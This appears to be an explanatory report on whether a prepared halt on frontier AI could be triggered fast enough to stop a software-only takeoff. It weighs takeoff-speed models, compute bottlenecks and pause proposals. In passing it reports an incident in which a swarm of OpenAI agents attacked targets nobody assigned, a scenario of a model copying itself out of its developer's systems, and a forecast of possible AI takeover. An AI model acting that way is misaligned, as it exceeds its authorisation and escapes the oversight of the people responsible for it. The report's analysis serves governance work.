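# Could a prepared halt on frontier AI act before a fast takeoff?

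## What a standby halt is and what it would have to outrun

A standby halt is a stop to the development of frontier AI that governments and companies prepare in advance and use only if danger appears. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which only a few companies build, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Preparing a halt means deciding who may order it, under what law, which work has to stop, and how outsiders could check that it has stopped.

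Interest in a prepared halt has grown because AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. If this greatly speeds up progress, a system that people cannot control might arrive only months after one that is merely useful. A government that began drafting its emergency powers during those months would probably finish too late, so advocates want slow work like this done in advance.

Unlike a permanent ban, which applies whether or not anyone has seen a danger, a standby halt takes effect only when triggered, and somebody can lift it. The difference may shrink in practice, since a halt could last for decades if nobody knows how to lift it safely.

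Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier AI improves, without necessarily stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, replied with the analogy of a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei would have the driver slow from 90 km/h to about 50, while Häggström thinks the driver has to stop. The disagreement depends on whether the slower driver could see the edge in time to brake.

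Acting against a single model is much narrower than either. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. An order like that changes who may use a finished model, but it leaves the company free to work on the next one, and a halt would have to stop that work.

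### What would have to stop

Developers train a model by using many chips to adjust billions of numbers inside it, step by step, until its outputs are good. These numbers, called weights, fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, even without the developer's consent. Running a trained model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Compute refers to both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without a public release.

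At a company whose models write code and run experiments, much of the research is inference by internally deployed models, with many small training runs mixed in. A halt that stopped only the big training runs would let this research continue, so the company could come out of the halt with better methods than it had going in. A halt could in principle still allow external inference, which means running existing models for outside customers. But the same chips can serve a customer in the morning and an AI researcher in the afternoon, and the two uses look much alike from outside the building.

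### Why AI that builds AI could speed up progress

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then help build still better ones. It comes in degrees, which Amodei describes in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). At one end, companies routinely use models to filter data or make chips run more efficiently, as they have for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor does the same. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and says that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon.

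Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is the most detailed public account of how far a company has moved along that range. The company published it on 4 June 2026, as Scientific American reported. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits in early 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines and not their worth. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

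Research matters more than coding for the question of acceleration, and AI models' results in research depend on how much a human has decided beforehand. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another trial, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

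The models were weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments at which a colleague had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So in the spring of 2026, the models could often improve on a researcher's bad decisions and seldom on good ones. But in September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation.

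Why should the last few human tasks matter so much? Favaro and Clark point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some parts get faster. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people would, and the rest stays at human speed. The whole then goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With AI doing 80% of the work at ten times human speed, the whole goes about 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could not push that past five. (The 80% is an example and has nothing to do with Anthropic's share of code.) At 95% the ceiling is twenty. At 100% this ceiling disappears, and the supply of chips and the running time of experiments set the pace. Anthropic has already met the effect in a small way, since human review of all the new code became a bottleneck.

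Recursive self-improvement changes the numbers in the formula as it goes. Each better model can take over a larger share of the work and do it faster, so the next model arrives sooner and takes over still more. Favaro and Clark allow that the trend could flatten, or that energy and chips could run short. They think it more likely that AI will do most of the work while people keep setting the direction. A fast takeoff is a move from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or less. It is a software-only takeoff if it comes from better algorithms and data alone, while the stock of chips stays the same. That case is the hardest for a halt because no new data centre has to be built before the danger arrives.

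### From a six-month pause to a prepared option

The best-known early call to stop came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signers wanted a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They were not asking to stop all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 30,000 people signed, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he saw as stuck in a "race to the bottom".

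Amodei later objected that nobody could have made good use of the pause proposed in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause that starts immediately and ends on a fixed date. It is much weaker against a pause held back until it would be useful, and it is no objection to preparing the means to pause in the meantime.

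Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed building the machinery for a halt in advance. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers regard human extinction as the likely result of superhuman AI on the present course. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for a worldwide halt that might last decades. They accept that the political will for it does not exist, so their main request is the more modest one to "preserve the option to halt". They call this option an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means by which a legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, could shut down dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. The switch could have several levels, with halts of different lengths or covering different activities, and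 a first version might work only inside the United States.

A standby halt is broadly the same idea, without the assumption that it must be global or last for decades. In Barnett and Scher's account, a halt may begin with an emergency, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's computers. Then comes a pause of months to years, which gives time to set up a lasting moratorium. The ability to contain the emergency and stop the work has to be ready from the first day, while a treaty can be finished later. They argue that if the American lead over China is small, the early pause will have to include China too. That would make the pause much harder to start quickly.

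Much of the design is still missing. Barnett and Scher list these open questions: whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, with what legal powers, and which components need a long lead time. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal, from April 2026, says that building the infrastructure could take years. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, are somewhat encouraging precedents. Barnett and Scher concede that neither is a close match, because AI will probably be extremely useful to armies and businesses up to the point where it has to be halted.

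A year later, Favaro and Clark expressed the same wish from inside the industry. In *When AI builds itself*, they wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They also explained why this option does not exist yet. Several leading developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped, although a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who judges. A single company can pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks that mostly changes who is in front.

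On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the missing tools. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,386 signatures. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both their companies endorsed the statement. The signers asked for "the option to buy time", not for a slowdown now. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, added that the tools have to exist "before we need them". Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

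By September some of the signers had gone further. Pachocki, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), believed that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer, and he hoped for voluntary slowdowns. In an essay that month, Amodei argued for slowing down now, on the grounds that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluator proposal. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models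 reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be policing itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Others thought the plan too weak. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

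Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build. That promise is useful only if Anthropic can recognize that the condition holds and stop in time. So even people who oppose a halt today have reason to care whether a prepared one would work.

### Activation time and warning time

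Activation time is the time from the first noticeable sign of danger until the dangerous work has stopped. Somebody has to detect the sign and grasp what it means, somebody with authority has to decide, and somebody has to enforce the decision in the data centres. Warning time starts at the same sign and ends when a halt would no longer help, perhaps because a model has escaped its developer's control, or because of diffusion, the spread of frontier capability to more actors through theft, open release, imitation or falling costs. A halt arrives in time if

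detection + decision + enforcement < warning time.

Warning time and activation time both start when a sign is noticeable, whether or not anyone has noticed it, so a week in which the evidence sits unread in a log counts against the halt. Preparation can make decision and enforcement much faster. It helps less with a danger that gives little or no sign of itself, and MIRI's researchers caution that nobody can count on a warning before a catastrophe. Acting on fainter signs would lengthen the warning time but cause more false alarms, meaning halts when no serious danger was present. A faster takeoff shortens the warning time without making legislatures or inspectors any faster. A proposed halt can therefore act in time only if its activation time is shorter than the warning time it would get.

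## How fast a software-only takeoff could run

The warning time before a fast takeoff depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts. Nobody has seen one, so every estimate comes from a model of how AI research would go once AI does most of it. The research group Forethought and the AI Futures Project have built the two best-known models. Their estimates range from a few months to many years. About a year is a reasonable middle value, but only a rough one, because the two groups measure the takeoff between different start and end points.

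### Why the doublings can speed up

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), the more detailed of two Forethought reports, starts from a company that has just automated all of its AI research. It supposes that AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, while its stock of chips stays the same. The estimate also assumes that nobody stops to study what the systems have done, check that it is safe or take legal advice, so a more cautious company would take longer.

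"Software" here covers everything that improves AI other than more chips, such as algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the programs that surround a model. When software gets twice as good, a company can run the equivalent of twice as many AI researchers on the same chips to work on the next improvement. But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Forethought's earlier report, by Eth and Davidson, explains which of these effects is stronger. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less.

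Suppose *r* is 1. The next doubling of software needs twice as much work as the last one, but there are now twice as many researchers, so it takes just as long. If *r* is 2, the next doubling needs about 1.4 times as much work, and twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. If *r* is one half, the next doubling needs four times as much work, so twice as many researchers take twice as long.

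In practice the changes are gentler, because twice as many researchers do not get twice as much done. They duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips to run their experiments. Davidson and Houlden write *p* for the number of times the pace of research doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. Then

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)).

Their median for *p* is 0.3, so doubling the labour raises the pace by only 23%. With *r* at 2, each doubling then takes 90% as long as the one before.

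Even so, the total can be short, because the doubling times form a geometric series. If the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes 80% as long, the second takes 1.6 months and the third about 1.3. All of them together, however many there are, take at most

2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 months.

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, and in this example they take just under nine months. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last, all ten take more than four years.

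Taken literally, the fast example has software becoming infinitely good in the tenth month. That cannot happen, because hardware limits what software can do. No program will ever let a pocket calculator think like a top expert. So Davidson and Houlden give software a ceiling, and they lower *r* by the same amount after every doubling so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. A takeoff in their model may speed up at first, but it always slows later and finally stops.

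### Forethought's estimate

The results depend mainly on three inputs: how much faster software progress becomes at the moment of full automation, how large *r* is at that moment, and how far software still is from its ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden measure in years of progress at the recent rate. The labour effect *p* matters less.

| Input | Range | Median | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
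| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Guess, informed by researchers' opinions and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | A measurement from image recognition, then five adjustments, mostly guesses |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 years of progress | 11 years | Guess |
| Effect of parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Mostly guess |

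The estimate of the initial speed-up rests mostly on opinion. Five AI researchers estimated that such systems would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and chips each account for half of recent progress, so this average implies a speed-up of about 10 times for software. When the researchers estimated the sources of speed-up one by one, their answers were nearly three times as high. A standard economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a conservative 8, noting that weaker AI may already have made many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives.

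The evidence for *r* is better, though still thin. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured how much more efficiently programs learned to recognise images over the years and compared this with growth in the number of researchers. Efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Davidson and Houlden double this figure to 2.8, because efficient training also gives more capable models, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3, because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer be growing, and to 1.7, because researchers could no longer make easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for diminishing returns as software approaches its ceiling.

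Progress would accelerate only if *r* is above 1, and the estimate of 1.2 is close to that threshold. Leaving out either of the two upward adjustments would put *r* below 1, while leaving out any one of the downward adjustments would raise it to roughly 1.6 or higher. The measurement alone therefore does not settle whether progress would accelerate. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that it would at about 60%.

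The ceiling on efficiency gains is the most speculative input. By one estimate, a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28. Matching human learning would then be a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. To estimate how much further gains could go, they assign a rough factor to each of the brain's limitations, such as too few years to learn in, slow signals and evolution's lack of foresight. They arrive at a total gain of 6 to 16 powers of ten and count each power of ten as a year of progress at the recent rate. For comparison, the largest gain they cite from Epoch AI's records is about a hundredfold in three years.

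Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from its range, and counted how often a given amount of overall AI progress happened within a short period.

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years' worth or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| Ten years' worth or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Arithmetic with the medians helps explain the table. By their estimate, software has recently been doubling every three months, and an eightfold speed-up shortens that to eleven days. Because only software is improving, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress at the recent rate. That is 24 doublings, which take about nine months at eleven days each. In this middle case, nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump. A takeoff could be over within a year even if *r* were exactly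 1 and progress never accelerated after the jump.

Three years of progress separated GPT-2, whose writing soon became incoherent, from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A takeoff would begin with systems that already match top experts in AI research, so Davidson and Houlden expect three more years' worth of progress to produce AI that is well beyond the best humans in many broad fields. If they are right, their model gives about a 40% chance of this happening within four months of full automation, provided that nobody slows it down.

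Davidson and Houlden's view falls between two older ones. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might plausibly take days or weeks, whereas Davidson and Houlden think that even 30 years of progress in one year would need a major new paradigm. In 2025, Erdil and Barnett doubted that a software-only takeoff would improve algorithms more than tenfold, while Davidson and Houlden expect an improvement of several factors of ten.

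They also tried two variants. A software improvement often has no effect until the company trains a new model with it, so in one variant the company has to spend part of its gains on shortening training runs. This hardly changed the results. In the other variant, AI speeds up research gradually for five years before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, presumably because this variant used more favourable values for *r* and the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden regard the calculation as back-of-the-envelope and advise against trusting more than one significant figure.

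### From Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts timing takeoff earlier, at the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People may still be choosing research directions, picking experiments and drawing lessons from them at that point, a skill the group calls research taste. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which has the taste of the best human researchers and makes all of them unnecessary. AI then improves itself until it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The last milestone is superintelligence, when AI's lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

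Research taste largely takes the place of *r* in this model. The doublings get shorter if AI's taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Faster coding helps less and less, because the company has a limited number of chips to run experiments on. At median settings, improvements in taste alone are too slow, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, as in the four-year example above. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. The model's stock of chips also keeps growing, which speeds up its takeoffs, so its results are not strictly for a software-only takeoff.

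With the settings that Lifland favoured in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of getting there in less than three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

This forecast was slower than the group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, in which superhuman coders, superhuman researchers and superintelligence all arrive within months of each other in 2027. The forecasters got those durations by estimating how long human researchers alone would need for each step, then dividing by the speed-up they expected from AI at that stage. A step that would take people five years takes three months if AI makes the research 20 times as fast. Each doubling of the speed-up took about 70% as long as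 the last. Only 17% of simulations in the newer model are that fast, mostly because the group now estimates AI's progress in taste from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other skills. Davidson and Houlden likewise give only about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the one in the group's median scenario.

The scenario's dates have also slipped. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace through the takeoff, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting into a single year. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportional delay, though, because the length of a takeoff depends on the strength of the feedback loop, and ordinary progress in 2025 revealed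 little about that.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* illustrated a proposed regulation with a figure of 1.5 years from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at full speed. The project was "highly uncertain about takeoff speed", but the figure suggests what it considered reasonable. In the same month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* began to simulate the leading company's training runs, based on the same reasoning as Forethought's retraining variant. In their model, this change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also set a minimum of six months for a quarter of the simulated takeoffs, to allow for steps that must happen in sequence.

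Only some of this model's inputs come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The forecasters now estimate the date of the Automated Coder mostly from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The evaluation group METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff had estimated it at about 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2, and guessed that an uplift of about 20 would correspond to an Automated Coder.

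The inputs that determine how long the takeoff lasts are even less certain. Lifland raised the assumed rate of improvement in research taste from 2.1 to 2.3 because of an evaluation by P-Zero Research that was still unpublished in August. Kokotajlo was already using 3. Both have to extrapolate, because there is no direct data on how taste improves beyond the human level. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids this problem by not modeling taste as a separate skill. For that reason, it presents its model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, and warns that the takeoff afterwards could be faster than the model implies. Kokotajlo also trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates.

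### What METR's measurement changed

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the forecasters a measurement from inside a leading company. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

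The factor of two is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore check the overall trend better than they can check AI's part in it.

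Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, showed that a doubling, though smaller than the speed-ups in Forethought's model, implies a far larger effect on the researchers themselves. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

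Cotra's figure for algorithms is also a rough check on Forethought's model. Davidson and Houlden expected software progress to become 2 to 32 times as fast at full automation, with a median of 8. If it is already 2 to 3 times as fast, as her figure suggests, part of that speedup has happened before full automation. The takeoff may then start less abruptly than in their main simulation, with more of the early acceleration coming before any clear milestone.

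The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations for the superhuman AI researcher range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulations that match the 1.7 figure.

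These are mostly arrival dates, but they also give some information about duration. If both milestones fall in 2027, less than twelve months separate them. Early automation also tends to come with a fast takeoff in the AI Futures Model, where the same settings that bring automation early often make the feedback loop strong. Among its simulations with superhuman coders in 2027, 35% had doublings that shortened faster than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo was unsure about this link and thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

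*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) is more restrained. It describes a feedback loop with three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made Davidson think that the first stage is much stronger than expected and the third a bit stronger. They changed Davidson's view of the second stage only slightly, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson concluded that whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation "could still go either way". Even if it did not, automating AI research would make progress much faster than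 it is now.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the last part of the forecast. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, so its findings cannot show how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would learn to beat experts in everything else. That might depend on collecting data from other fields, which takes time however clever the researcher is. The AI Futures Model treats this step as more of the same research, an assumption the new measurement does not test. If Tadepalli is right, the takeoff would take longer than the group expects, but the extra time would come at the end, after AI had replaced human researchers.

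## Whether chips and data would slow it down

A takeoff could be over within months if software keeps improving quickly on a fixed stock of chips. The main objection is that researchers must test a new training method to know whether it works, and testing takes compute. A company with a million AI researchers would soon have more ideas than its chips could test, and another million would only add to the backlog. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance would need more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

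### A ceiling on speed

Economists describe production from two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses it to make the objection precise before disputing it:

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for research, and *L* is the amount of research labour, both human and artificial. All three equal 1 today. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour. The parameter *ρ* measures how well compute and labour can replace each other. At *ρ* = 1 they are interchangeable. As *ρ* approaches 0, the formula approaches *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*), where more labour always raises the pace, but by less each time. If *ρ* is negative, more labour on the same chips can raise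 the pace only up to a ceiling.

Suppose that the two inputs have equal weight, the chips stay fixed, and *ρ* is −0.2. Then *L*^*ρ* is 1 divided by the fifth root of *L*, which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. What remains is

*Y* = (1/2)^(−5) = 2^5 = 32.

So an unlimited number of AI researchers, however clever, would make software improve only about 30 times as fast as today. Even with 900 times its human research labour, the company in Davidson and Houlden's model would reach only about 10 times today's pace.

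The table applies the formula to that company for several values of *ρ*. The last two columns give the time needed for six years' worth of software progress, which Davidson and Houlden expect to take AI well beyond the best humans in many fields.

| *ρ* | Pace with 900 times the labour | Ceiling | Six years' progress with 900 times the labour | Six years' progress at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
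| −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 years | 3 years |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 15 months | 13 months |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 | 7 months | just over 2 months |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 | 4 months | 2 days |
| 0 | 30 | none | just over 2 months | no minimum |

These times would be longer if ideas got harder to find, and shorter if better software supplied still more labour. Either way, a ceiling of 30 would do little to slow the takeoff, because a company working at that pace would make a year's worth of software progress every twelve days. The takeoff would last well over a year only if *ρ* were around −0.4 or lower.

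Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett based their doubts about a software-only takeoff on roughly that value, which they took from a study of American manufacturing. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

### Whether AI research works like a factory

Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They mostly come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while a takeoff would change it by factors of thousands or more. They also measure what happens when a firm adds workers, but a takeoff would add smarter and faster ones. In a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

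*ρ* also depends on the timescale. Over decades it seems to be close to 0, possibly because firms find ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. A factory needs years to reorganise like that, but AI researchers that think quickly might do it in days or weeks, for example by running smaller experiments or stopping hopeless ones early.

The most interesting reply is that research needs experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments nearly as big as the largest training runs are useful, and that their number stays fixed. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress has not slowed.

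Forethought puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0, partly because a ceiling below 10 seems implausible. It bases that judgement on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, and a sceptic could accept the low ceiling instead.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how easily AI companies can substitute labour for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), which is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If *σ* is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, there is a ceiling on what additional labour can achieve without more compute.

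The two estimates support opposite conclusions. With compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution (*σ*) was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. With near-frontier experiments as the input, *σ* was −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

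The two answers disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if compute could replace researchers. But frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as they would if researchers' work could not replace them.

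The data cannot show which description is right, and there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

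If *σ* is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows explosive growth only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible. Historical estimates support their view, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). But explosive growth here means growth that keeps accelerating without limit, and progress could become too fast for a halt long before it met that definition. With *ρ* at −0.2, *σ* is 0.83 and growth could not be explosive, yet in the table the six years' progress takes only about seven months.

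### Software gains that need bigger training runs

Chips could also slow progress by limiting the size of the final training run, however many experiments came before it. Epoch AI notes in an essay on software progress that some improvements that do little for small models greatly help large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared an older kind of language network with the modern design. The modern design was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 training calculations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. Extended to the scale of recent frontier models, the trend gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from two innovations.

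If this is typical, some of the gains credited to researchers came from buying more chips, and those gains would stop in a software-only takeoff. If half of the measured doublings in software came from larger training runs, Davidson and Houlden's *r*, their measure of the returns to research, would be 0.6 instead of 1.2, and each doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before. If doublings still took eleven days at the start, six years' worth of software progress would take more than five years instead of about nine months. This would slow progress much more than a ceiling of 30 would.

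But the evidence for it is thin. The study ran small-scale experiments and extrapolated the results across about five powers of ten. Better training data may explain much of the measured progress instead, and a company could keep improving its data without buying chips. Epoch AI's essay also estimates that software efficiency has been improving about tenfold a year, rather than the threefold assumed in earlier estimates of *r*, which raises *r* again.

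On balance, the essay considers an explosion less likely than before, but gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year. Forethought argues the other side but gives 10 to 40% for a nearly identical event, so the two disagree less about the odds than their arguments suggest. Erdil remains among the more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert.

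### Data that takes time to collect

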